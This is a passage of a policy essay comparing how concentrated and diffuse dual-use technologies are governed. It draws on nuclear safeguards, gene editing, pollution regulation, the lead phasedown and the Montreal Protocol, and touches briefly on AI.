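# Governing concentrated and diffuse dual-use technologies: nuclear weapons, gene editing and AI

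## Dual-use technology and who is able to build it

A dual-use technology has beneficial or civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. Nuclear fission generates about a tenth of the world's electricity and also powers atomic bombs. The gene-editing methods used to treat inherited disease could also make a microbe more dangerous. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them to break in.

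Governments have tried for eighty years to preserve the uses they want from dual-use technologies and prevent the others, with very uneven success. One plausible reason is that the technologies differ in who can build them. No private individual has ever made a nuclear weapon, whereas school pupils edit the genes of harmless bacteria in class. AI falls between the two, because the most capable models are very expensive to train but almost free to copy.

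### Two meanings of dual use

EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's export-control regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". Exporters need authorisation for anything on a list that includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and marine equipment. The American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), use a slightly wider definition. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a civil item can also be dual-use if it has terrorist applications. The arms-control scholar Elisa Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016) quotes an older American wording that covered only "military and other strategic uses".

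Research policy instead defines dual use in terms of benefit and harm. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) asks laboratory leaders to consider whether their work could serve beneficial and harmful ends, whoever pursues them. A 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on bioterrorism did much to establish this usage. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, describes that report as a departure because it located the danger in research itself, whereas earlier policy had tried to stop technologies and materials from spreading. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* defines misuse as something that can happen in civilian or military settings.

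A technology can be dual-use by the exporters' definition but not by the researchers'. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) mentions a quantum-based scanner that looks for brain damage in service personnel after exposure to blasts. Civilian hospitals could use it too, so it has both a civil and a military use and fits the exporters' definition. It falls outside the researchers' definition because it is hard to think of a way to hurt anyone with it. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens conclude that calling a technology "dual-use" does not settle whether any particular use of it is right or wrong.

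The wording of policy keeps changing. Until this July, the United States regulated "dual use research of concern". The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* reproduces the definition, which covers life-sciences research whose results could be "directly misapplied" to threaten health, agriculture or national security. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy and sorts experiments by outcome, such as whether they make an organism more transmissible.

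Writers on AI have mostly used "dual-use" in the benefit-and-harm sense. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the term "dual-use foundation models". *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the order based that label on what such models might be able to do, including helping to develop biological weapons and deceiving the public.

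### What a nuclear weapon needs and what CRISPR does

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Raising that share, called enrichment, is difficult and expensive. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the rest. The physicist James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016), estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs a few hundred million dollars or more, even for a state working from stolen designs. Nuclear Monitor (2008), summarising the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, calls producing the material the hardest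 step in making a weapon. Other steps are also hard, and Harris, in *Concluding Observations* (2016), judges that a weapon that works and reaches its target takes a dedicated national programme.

CRISPR is a method of changing the DNA of living cells, adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. Bacteria store fragments of past viruses in their own DNA and use them to recognise and cut the same viruses when they return. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that scientists could redirect this defence to cut DNA of their choice. A short RNA molecule, the guide, matches the target DNA and leads a protein, usually Cas9, to cut it. The cell then repairs the cut, often imperfectly, which disables the gene. If the scientist has supplied a replacement sequence, the cell may copy that in. Earlier editing tools needed a newly engineered protein for every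 target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new guide, which commercial suppliers make to order. Doctors now treat sickle-cell disease with cells edited in this way.

People often say "CRISPR" when they mean modern biotechnology in general, which confuses discussions of risk. Gene editing alters DNA that a cell already has. DNA synthesis builds new DNA from chemical ingredients, following a sequence stored on a computer. Work with pathogens, the organisms that cause disease, involves growing and handling them, which requires suitable facilities and experienced staff. A laboratory can do any one of these without the others. *Consent and its discontents*, an article on research with health data, presents the synthesis of viral genomes as the textbook case of dual use in biology, and that synthesis does not depend on CRISPR. By itself, a fall in the price of gene editing is therefore weak evidence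 of how easily anyone could make a biological weapon.

### Concentrated and diffuse capability

A capability is concentrated when only a few actors can acquire it, because it needs scarce materials, a lot of capital or a large organisation. It is diffuse when many actors can acquire it with ordinary money, equipment and skill. The terms describe individual capabilities, and a single technology can include both kinds. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can make at least some of the non-nuclear components used in nuclear facilities. Only fifteen states operate enrichment or reprocessing plants.

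The most developed account of the role of money and organisation is the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that a new way of fighting spreads more slowly, and fewer states attempt it, the more money and organisational capital it demands. He calls the money an adopter must raise financial intensity. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and is lower where civilian buyers want the same technology. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates it from how broadly a force defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime. Under the theory, a state that tries to adopt an innovation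 succeeds if it has enough of both resources.

The cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* show that a method can be cheap but still hard for an organisation to adopt. Aircraft carriers demand a great deal of both money and organisational capacity. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recalls that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 and used its aircraft mainly to spot for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned the ship into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Suicide bombing costs little but also demands a great deal of an organisation. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book notes that the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both long established, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

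In Horowitz's theory, nuclear weapons rate high on financial cost and low on organisational capital. His measure of organisational capital concerns how much an armed force must change to use a weapon, and an air force that already flies bombers has to change rather little. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, was one of the largest industrial enterprises of its day, but the size of the organisation that produces a weapon matters in his theory only because it adds to the financial cost.

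Critics have found the organisational half of the theory the weaker one. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital, so an analyst may be tempted to infer it from the success it is supposed to explain. Other critics, in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, argue that a terrorist group's size would be a better measure of its flexibility than its age.

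Another criticism in the Yale review is that the theory covers supply but neglects demand. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea dropped its programme once it had American protection. Demand matters less to the narrower question of who *could* build something, but North Korea's case shows that what a government can afford depends on how much it is willing to take from everything else. Horowitz himself expects the financial barrier to nuclear weapons to fall over time as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience.

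Money alone is not enough to build a nuclear weapon, because fissile material is scarce. Many companies and a fair number of individuals could spend a few hundred million dollars, but none of them has a nuclear weapon. Fissile material has no open market, and the plants that make it need a government's licence or protection.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing a task and working with experts, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that countries find it hard to absorb foreign innovations without the tacit knowledge of the places that developed them. Publishing instructions spreads a capability less when the task depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

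Ease of copying makes a technology more diffuse, but how much depends on the work a copy saves. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology taken from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. The theft spared them years of design work, but each still had to build and run a plant. Someone who copies a computer program has a working version at once. Horowitz's 2018 article notes that training a complex AI algorithm takes expensive hardware, while running the finished one takes far less. The same capability can therefore be concentrated when someone first creates it and diffuse afterwards.

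### Destructive power, markets and defence

The number of actors who can build a weapon is separate from how much damage it can do. Harris rates both nuclear and biological weapons as able to cause massive loss of life, but the materials and equipment for biological weapons are far more widely available. Almost no state can build an aircraft carrier, even though a carrier cannot destroy a country.

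A market can have few sellers even when many others could make the product. Microsoft has dominated office software for decades, but any competent team of programmers can write a word processor, and several give theirs away. If Microsoft refused to sell, customers would go elsewhere. Buyers of power reactors would find that harder. Acton counts vendors from just seven countries, and a newcomer would face high financial and technical barriers, so few sell reactors because few are able to build them.

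The balance between attack and defence is also distinct from access, though people often confuse the two. Harris holds that biological and information technology favour the attacker, because attacks are generally easier to mount than to stop, and that the difficulty of tracing an attack to its source weakens deterrence. Wide access to a weapon is most dangerous where no easy defence exists, but a weapon can be hard to defend against and still belong to very few, as nuclear missiles do. The balance can also shift for the same weapon. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped the offence when only one army had it. Once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it produced the stalemate of the First World War's trenches.

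### Orwell's rule and Joy's warning

Ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the newspapers had ignored the most urgent question about the new weapon: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" President Truman's remarks suggested the bomb was so expensive that only three or four countries could make it, whereas earlier rumours had suggested that a lone madman in a laboratory might blow up civilisation once physicists had split the atom.

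Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because a workshop almost anywhere could produce one. People who repeat his rule tend to leave out his condition that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only as long as there is no answer to it.

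Orwell forecast that two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another and tacitly agreed never to use the bomb among themselves, would rule everyone else through a "peace that is no peace". He was roughly right about how few states would have the bomb. Nine have nuclear weapons today, more than he expected but still very few after eight decades. His political prediction was less accurate. He thought the bomb would make the outlook for subject peoples still more hopeless, but most of the colonial world became independent within a generation. Algeria won its independence from France in 1962, two years after France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert. Expensive weapons that a state has no good way of using against a rebellion leave rifles about as useful to rebels as they were before.

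Half a century later Bill Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described the reverse situation. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) observed that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, or at least large-scale activity. He expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the American recluse whose home-made bombs killed three people over seventeen years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist", Joy wrote, meaning that such a person has the will to commit mass murder but lacks the means. He proposed that scientists give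 up some lines of research altogether.

Joy warned that individuals and small groups would be able to do what only states could do before, and that an engineered organism or a tiny robot, unlike a bomb, might multiply. Either claim could be true without the other. Smallpox, for example, replicates, but almost nobody can get hold of it. The claim about access is weak because Joy said that knowledge "alone" would be enough, which overlooks tacit knowledge. Sixteen years after Joy wrote, Harris found that more and more people could create a modified pathogen, but that turning one into an effective weapon remained much harder than most people believe.

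Orwell and Joy agree on the mechanism, but Orwell was more hopeful about where it could lead. He thought a cheap weapon could give people a chance to revolt against the state, though he allowed that a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might plunge the world back into barbarism. Joy was concerned almost entirely with that second possibility, because a weapon that kills indiscriminately and in great numbers is far more useful to someone who hates everybody than to a popular uprising.

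### Harris's ordering of three technologies

Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, followed by biological technology and then information technology. She adapts the ranking from a 2006 National Academy of Sciences study, which ordered the same three by how far policy might stop their spread. The entries below are condensed from her comparison and describe the world as she saw it in 2016.

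| Harris, 2016 | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| Difficulty of making weapons | Weapons-grade material hard and costly to produce | Altered pathogens increasingly cheap; weaponising and spreading them hard | Many cyber weapons very cheap and easy; the most advanced hard |
| What there is to control | A short list of materials, plants and reactors | Over 125 pathogens and toxins; 9 categories of equipment | No special materials or facilities |
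| Who has it | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants; fewer than 10 suppliers | Many kinds of laboratory in many countries | Anyone with a computer |
| Legitimate uses | Few | Extensive | Unlimited |
| Possible effects | Mass death and physical destruction | Mass death; contamination | Nuisance to large economic damage; deaths only indirectly |

For scale, Harris also gives an estimate of fifteen billion internet-connected devices at the time. The regulatory record she assembles fits the line well. States have treaties against nuclear and biological weapons, but international inspectors only for nuclear material. No treaty prohibited cyber weapons, which governments and teenage hackers were using daily.

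Harris's line also reflects the harm each technology can do and the kind of actor that runs it, as well as concentration. She suggests that cyberattacks may have escaped concerted control partly because they had killed nobody. There are only three cases, and most of these properties rise and fall together across them. Nuclear technology is the hardest to acquire, has the fewest civilian uses, and has been dominated by governments from the start. The ordering fits the idea that concentration makes a technology governable, but it would look much the same if the cause were distinguishability (how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use) or integration (how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology).

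## Regulating a few large sources and many small ones

Harris's three technologies differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of concentration. Pollution law offers closer comparisons. The same amount of nitrogen can enter a river from one factory pipe or from a thousand fields. To reduce it, a government must deal with one owner in the first case and a thousand in the second.

### Why large plants are easy to regulate

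Heavy industry is concentrated mainly because small plants cannot compete. The smallest output at which a plant's cost per unit stops falling, which economists call the minimum efficient scale, is very large in oil refining, bulk chemicals and steel. This is partly because the metal needed for a tank grows with its surface area, while the amount it can process grows with its volume. Chemical engineers therefore use the rule of thumb that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a plant with ten times the capacity costs only about four times as much, so a newcomer who builds the smaller plant pays about two and a half times as much per unit of capacity.

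A refinery also stays in one place, with crude oil arriving by pipeline or tanker and fuel leaving through a few gates. Both are invoiced, so an inspector can compare what the plant bought with what it sold. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Petroleum Refinery National Case Results*, only 37 settlements covered companies that refine over 95 per cent of the country's oil. The industry's emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides have fallen by about three-quarters since the first settlement in 2000, though the settlements may not account for all of the decline.

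Inspecting a large source costs less per unit of risk than inspecting many small ones, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a large plant emits 10,000 tonnes of a pollutant and a thorough inspection costs $50,000, or $5 a tonne. If ten thousand workshops emit one tonne each and a quick visit to each costs $500, covering the same emissions costs $500 a tonne, and the authority has to find the workshops first. However, a plant that employs thousands of people and supplies a whole region is hard for a regulator to shut down.

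### Eight instruments

Licences and inspections are only two of the ways to control a risk. Each instrument below works only under some conditions.

| Instrument | What it is | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission that an operator must hold before starting an activity, usually with conditions | Operators the authority can find, and the power to stop anyone without a licence |
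| Inspection | A check of sites or records to see whether an operator follows the rules | Known sites, something measurable, and enough inspectors |
| Export control | A requirement to get permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad | Buyers who cannot make the item themselves, and agreement among the countries that can |
| Size threshold | A level of capacity, output or quantity below which a rule is looser or does not apply | Risk that rises with size, and operators who cannot easily split up or hide their size |
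| Liability | A duty to pay for harm after causing it | An injurer whom victims can identify and who has enough money |
| Professional norm | A standard that members of an occupation expect of one another | Shared training, and colleagues or employers who notice breaches and react |
| Control of suppliers | Limits on how much of an input its makers may produce, or to whom they may sell it | Few suppliers, and no easy way around them |
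| Resilience | Society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm after a capability has spread | Investment before the harm occurs, and damage from which recovery is possible |

A professional norm costs the state almost nothing and reaches people inspectors will never visit, but it does little to restrain someone who does not care what colleagues think. Resilience is the only instrument in the table that still helps once a determined attacker has everything needed for an attack.

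### Paying for harm or preventing it

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) examines when a society should make people pay for accidents they cause and when it should regulate them beforehand. He names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

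A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the first three into mathematics. Someone spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society does best if that person minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A person who faces only liability minimises something else:

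*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the value of the injurer's assets. The formula uses the smaller of *h* and *y* because injurers can't pay more than they have. If the victim might not sue, or the harm exceeds the injurer's assets, the injurer takes too little care.

In a hypothetical example, an accident at a large plant could do $200 million of harm. The company that owns the plant is worth $1 billion and would be sued nine times out of ten, so it expects to pay $180 million per accident, or 90 per cent of the harm. In the same example, each of ten thousand small users could do $2 million of harm, but owns only $50,000 and would be sued one time in five. Such a user expects to pay $10,000 per accident, or 0.5 per cent of the harm. Gaps of this kind are common when harm is hard to trace and the person who caused it is not rich.

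Courts can make up for a low chance of suit by awarding higher damages. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) calculates the award by dividing the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay. For the small user, this raises damages from $2 million to $10 million, but the increase doesn't add to deterrence if the user has only $50,000. Shavell's other remedies include criminal penalties and making a second party pay if it has some control over the injurer.

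Regulation applies even when the people who cause harm could not pay damages or their victims would not sue, but it requires more information from the state than liability does. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell operators apart, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk operators then spend too much on care and high-risk ones too little. A regulator can learn the details of a single large plant and write conditions to match, but for ten thousand users it has to rely on a uniform rule, which works well only if they are much alike. Regulators do sometimes know more than the people they regulate. Few motorists in the 1970s, for example, could have known that the lead in their exhaust was harming children's brains.

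Courts and regulators also differ in their running costs. A court acts only after someone has suffered harm, whereas regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm occurs, as Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Visiting ten thousand users once a year at $500 each costs $5 million a year, even if only ten of them would ever have caused an accident. Ten lawsuits would probably cost less in total, although Shavell cites estimates that litigation consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

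For the large plant, the model usually favours using both regulation and liability. The required standard can then be somewhat lower than under regulation alone, because the fear of damages pushes the riskiest operators beyond it. Some companies can do more harm than they could ever pay for, a problem that Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, finds among firms as well as individuals. In those cases, governments have to rely mainly on regulation. For the ten thousand small users, liability deters very little and inspection costs a great deal. Because the model concerns accidents, it assumes that people try to minimise the cost of care plus damages. Liability is weaker still against deliberate misuse, since someone who wants to cause harm is not trying to do that.

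### Factory outfalls and farm runoff

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory that discharges through a pipe is a "point source" and needs a permit. The Center for Progressive Reform explains that the Act does not directly regulate general runoff from farms, forestry and car parks, known as nonpoint pollution. The government mostly offers money and advice to reduce this runoff.

US states must set pollution limits for waters that fail quality standards. For *Clean Water Act* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked state officials about a representative sample of 191 such limits, all more than five years old. The officials reported that 83 per cent of the limits had met their targets for point sources, through permits, while 20 per cent had met their targets for nonpoint sources. According to the Water Environment Federation (2014), GAO estimated that repairing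 the waters damaged by nonpoint pollution would take more than 1,000 years at past rates of funding and restoration.

The gap between 83 and 20 per cent reflects the law as well as the number of sources. EPA has no direct authority to make landowners control runoff, so nobody knows how well compulsory rules for farms would have worked. Congress decided which sources need permits partly for political reasons. For example, water that drains back from irrigated fields needs no permit, even when it leaves through a pipe. When Congress extended the Act to nonpoint pollution in 1987, some members described the voluntary approach as a starting point, to be changed if it failed. GAO urged Congress to reconsider that approach, but closed the recommendation in 2017 because Congress had not acted.

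Runoff is also hard to reconcile with Shavell's view that the law mostly chooses sensibly between liability and regulation. People downstream can rarely tell which farm polluted their water, so they are unlikely to sue, which by his criteria is a reason to regulate. The cost of supervising so many farms probably outweighs that reason, and farmers have probably also been better than factory owners at resisting regulation. Pollution from these neglected sources has undone much of the progress made with factories. Few of the damaged waters in the survey fully met the standards, and GAO found in 2012 that nonpoint pollution was still the leading cause of damage to American waters.

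### Taking lead out at the refinery

Exhaust fumes come from even more places than farm runoff, but American regulators removed almost all the lead from them. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines knocking. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how EPA removed it by regulating refineries, of which there were about 250 by the mid-1980s, so it did not have to inspect motorists. The agency compared the lead that refineries reported using with the sales figures of the companies that made the additive. It limited lead to 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol in 1982, 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986, and a complete ban followed in 1996. Lead use had already dropped to less than one per cent of its former level by 1988, according to the notice of the ban in the Federal Register (1996).

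EPA also regulated carmakers. From the 1975 model year, new cars had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so they needed unleaded petrol. EPA made manufacturers fit these cars with fuel inlets that accepted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps. Some drivers still found ways to put in the cheaper leaded fuel, but the design made most policing unnecessary. Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 per cent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or over half a million tons, to the limits on refineries. The rest came from the replacement of old cars, which was partly a result of the rules for carmakers.

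The EPA estimated that the programme would add $608 million to refining costs in 1986 and produce $7.8 billion in benefits, both in 1983 dollars. Most of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in men, an effect whose size was uncertain, but the estimated benefits exceeded the costs even without it.

The difficulties came from the small firms. About 60 per cent of refineries counted as small under the 1979 rules, and the smallest could use 2.65 grams of lead per gallon, while large ones were limited to 0.5. EPA later removed the exemptions. A court upheld the agency's conclusion that lead from small refiners endangered health in both cities and the countryside (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

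To lower the cost of compliance, EPA let refineries that used less lead than the limit sell credits for the difference. The limit was an amount per gallon, so anyone could earn credits by diluting leaded petrol with alcohol. By early 1986, about 600 "alcohol blenders", mostly large service stations, had joined the market, more than twice the number of refineries. Their error-ridden reports disrupted EPA's computer system, and some sellers of invalid credits may have vanished before anyone caught them. The agency had expected a few large refiners to commit most of the violations, but a fairly large number of small ones did. It had to start auditing suspects individually, and in 1987 alone it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

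### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray deodorant. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) reports that less than 2 per cent of CFCs and the related halons escaped during manufacture. Nearly all the rest escaped during use, testing or disposal, from users too scattered to monitor. But only a few factories made the chemicals. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) notes that in the mid-1970s a single company, DuPont, had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

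The United States first restricted one use of CFCs, banning most CFC aerosols in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Reporting companies' output of the two main CFCs fell from about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, but rose back to 806,000 by 1987 as CFC use grew in other countries and for other purposes. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost a fifth of the world market because of the ban.

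The Montreal Protocol of 1987 regulated supply instead. It limited each country's production and consumption of CFCs, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government could work out both from the records of a few manufacturers and its customs service, without counting the refrigerators that used CFCs. The first version froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989 and required a cut to half that level by 1998. Governments later tightened it into a complete phase-out. *Montreal Protocol*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, explains that the treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Non-members without CFC factories would eventually have had nowhere to buy CFCs, and manufacturers could not escape the limits by moving production to non-member countries. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* gives world production of ozone-depleting substances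 as 1.2 million tons in 1986, 80,000 in 2006 and 23,000 in 2016.

Such a treaty was practicable because there were few suppliers, and it helped that they came to want one. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont, which said it was following the science, supported limits largely because CFCs had become barely profitable. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Appliance makers could afford the increase because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's price. Regulators should expect more resistance when they ask a supplier to give up a profitable product and get nothing in return.

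### Diffuse use with concentrated supply

Millions of people drove cars and owned refrigerators, but they all depended on products that only a few firms made. Cases like these, where use is diffuse but supply is concentrated, form a separate category. They have a choke point, a step that few suppliers control and users cannot easily avoid, so regulating it reaches everyone downstream. Nuclear safeguards, the screening of DNA orders and export controls on AI chips are all attempts to regulate at a choke point.

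A choke point stops working if users can switch to something else that does the same damage. Refrigeration firms replaced many CFCs with related chemicals called HCFCs, which harm the ozone layer much less. But HCFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, so the switch did much less for the climate than for the ozone layer.

New suppliers are another threat, and a successful restriction can attract them by raising the product's price. A few multinational companies at first held the patents on making HFCs, a later group of substitutes for CFCs. The American climate-policy organisation C2ES (2015) reports that other firms, some of them in developing countries, then developed their own processes. These newcomers helped by making the replacement cheaper, but the spread of know-how can also lead to renewed production of a banned product. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, although legal production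 had ended. Official production figures would not have revealed this increase, much of which atmospheric scientists traced to eastern China.

Controlling suppliers also fails when users can make the product themselves. A few dozen plants produce most of America's nitrogen fertiliser, so a government could limit its sale, but a livestock farm produces its own nitrogen as manure. The problem is much worse for anything users can copy, because they no longer need the supplier after the first sale.

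Fertiliser is also harder to regulate than lead or CFCs because governments want farmers to keep using it. Governments wanted almost no lead in petrol and eventually almost no CFCs, so they could simply reduce the total. How much fertiliser reaches a river depends on when and where each farmer spreads it. Like fertiliser, most dual-use technology has legitimate uses that governments want to continue. Its suppliers therefore have to serve legitimate customers and refuse dangerous ones, which requires them to know who is buying and what for.

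## Nuclear weapons: control through fissile material

Governments have built most of their nuclear controls around fissile material, the choke point in making a bomb. They also want nuclear power stations to keep running, so they cannot ban uranium and plutonium the way they banned lead in petrol. The rules have to let a civilian industry use both materials while keeping them out of bombs.

### The cost of material and the cost of knowledge

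The Manhattan Project spent roughly twenty times as much on producing fissile material as on designing and assembling bombs. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion. About 63 per cent of that went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous plants enriched uranium, and 21 per cent to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos received about 4 per cent.

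Los Alamos had employed some of the best physicists in the world, so it was unclear how much of its work an ordinary country could repeat. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California tried to find out. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), it asked two physicists fresh from their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965 and Pipkorn left a year later. They could use Livermore's computers, but managers made them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing so that its members' facial expressions could not give anything away.

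Livermore's Nth Country Experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, with a hypothetical test of the finished design. An experienced designer at the laboratory later told Dobson that the device, if built, would have exploded with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

This does not prove that anyone could build a bomb, though people sometimes retell it that way. The three men ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the same designer doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also did not have to make any components, and a paper design tests very little of the tacit knowledge that fabrication requires.

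The records also include an estimate of the imaginary country's costs, in which plutonium is "the major expense". Plants to produce it would have cost about $60 million in the money of the time, and running them would have taken several hundred people and around $10 million a year. The design needed only two or three people for three years.

### What the treaty asks of each side

American officials at first doubted that inspection could work. Acton recounts that the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which shaped the first American plan for controlling atomic energy, dismissed any ban that relied on inspectors. The United States then kept its nuclear technology to itself until 1954, the year after President Eisenhower offered to share it for peaceful purposes and proposed an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency later became responsible for checking how countries used the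 technology.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made those checks general. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In return, all members promise to exchange civilian nuclear technology as fully as possible and to work in good faith towards disarmament. Acton quotes an American official who called the disarmament clause "an essentially hortatory statement". Many non-aligned states take it more seriously and cite the failure to disarm when they oppose stricter safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003.

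The NPT does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. Most members hold that they may run any nuclear plant, provided they declare the material and do not make a weapon, though the United States reads the text more narrowly. A government can therefore come quite close to building a bomb without breaking the rules, and the system depends on detecting any further step.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

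Safeguards start with each government keeping accounts of the nuclear material in its country and declaring them to the IAEA. Acton cites a leaked agency document from 2012 that lists 71 states, most of them developing countries, as routinely missing their deadlines.

Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. This is possible because uranium and plutonium neither appear nor vanish except inside a reactor. At an enrichment plant, for instance, all the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out again, in either the product or the waste. For any plant and any period, the inspectors can calculate:

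*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

With perfect measurements, the answer would be zero unless someone had removed material. In practice, inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and use cameras and seals to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. They cannot measure everything in a large country, so they check a selection, which gives them statistical confidence but not certainty.

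The IAEA judges whether a discrepancy is worrying by comparing it with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some experts think both figures are too high, because even a beginner might be able to make a bomb with less.

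At a big plant, measurement errors can be much larger than that. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated their effect at the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Such a plant takes in about 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1 per cent, or 8,000 kilograms, is plutonium. Suppose the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent of that plutonium, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms down to one year in twenty, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kilograms. A theft has to exceed that threshold by another 132 kilograms for them to detect it nineteen times out of twenty. The smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect from the accounts is therefore 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Miller used slightly different inputs and also got more than thirty.

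In 2003 Japan disclosed that its much smaller plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than it should have separated. Recalculation later cut the gap to 59 kilograms, still seven significant quantities, and nobody found any sign of theft. Inspectors respond to the problem by taking stock more often and by monitoring the plant with cameras and instruments, so a thief would have to evade those as well as the material accounting. These measures help a good deal against a sudden large theft but less against a slow one.

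Safeguards cannot physically prevent a government from taking its own fissile material. Acton compares them to a burglar alarm, which deters only if somebody is likely to respond. When inspectors report a violation, the IAEA's 35-country board decides whether to declare the country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

### The Additional Protocol

For its first two decades, the NPT system concentrated on plants that governments had declared. Its designers presumably thought that making fissile material was too big to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme for years.

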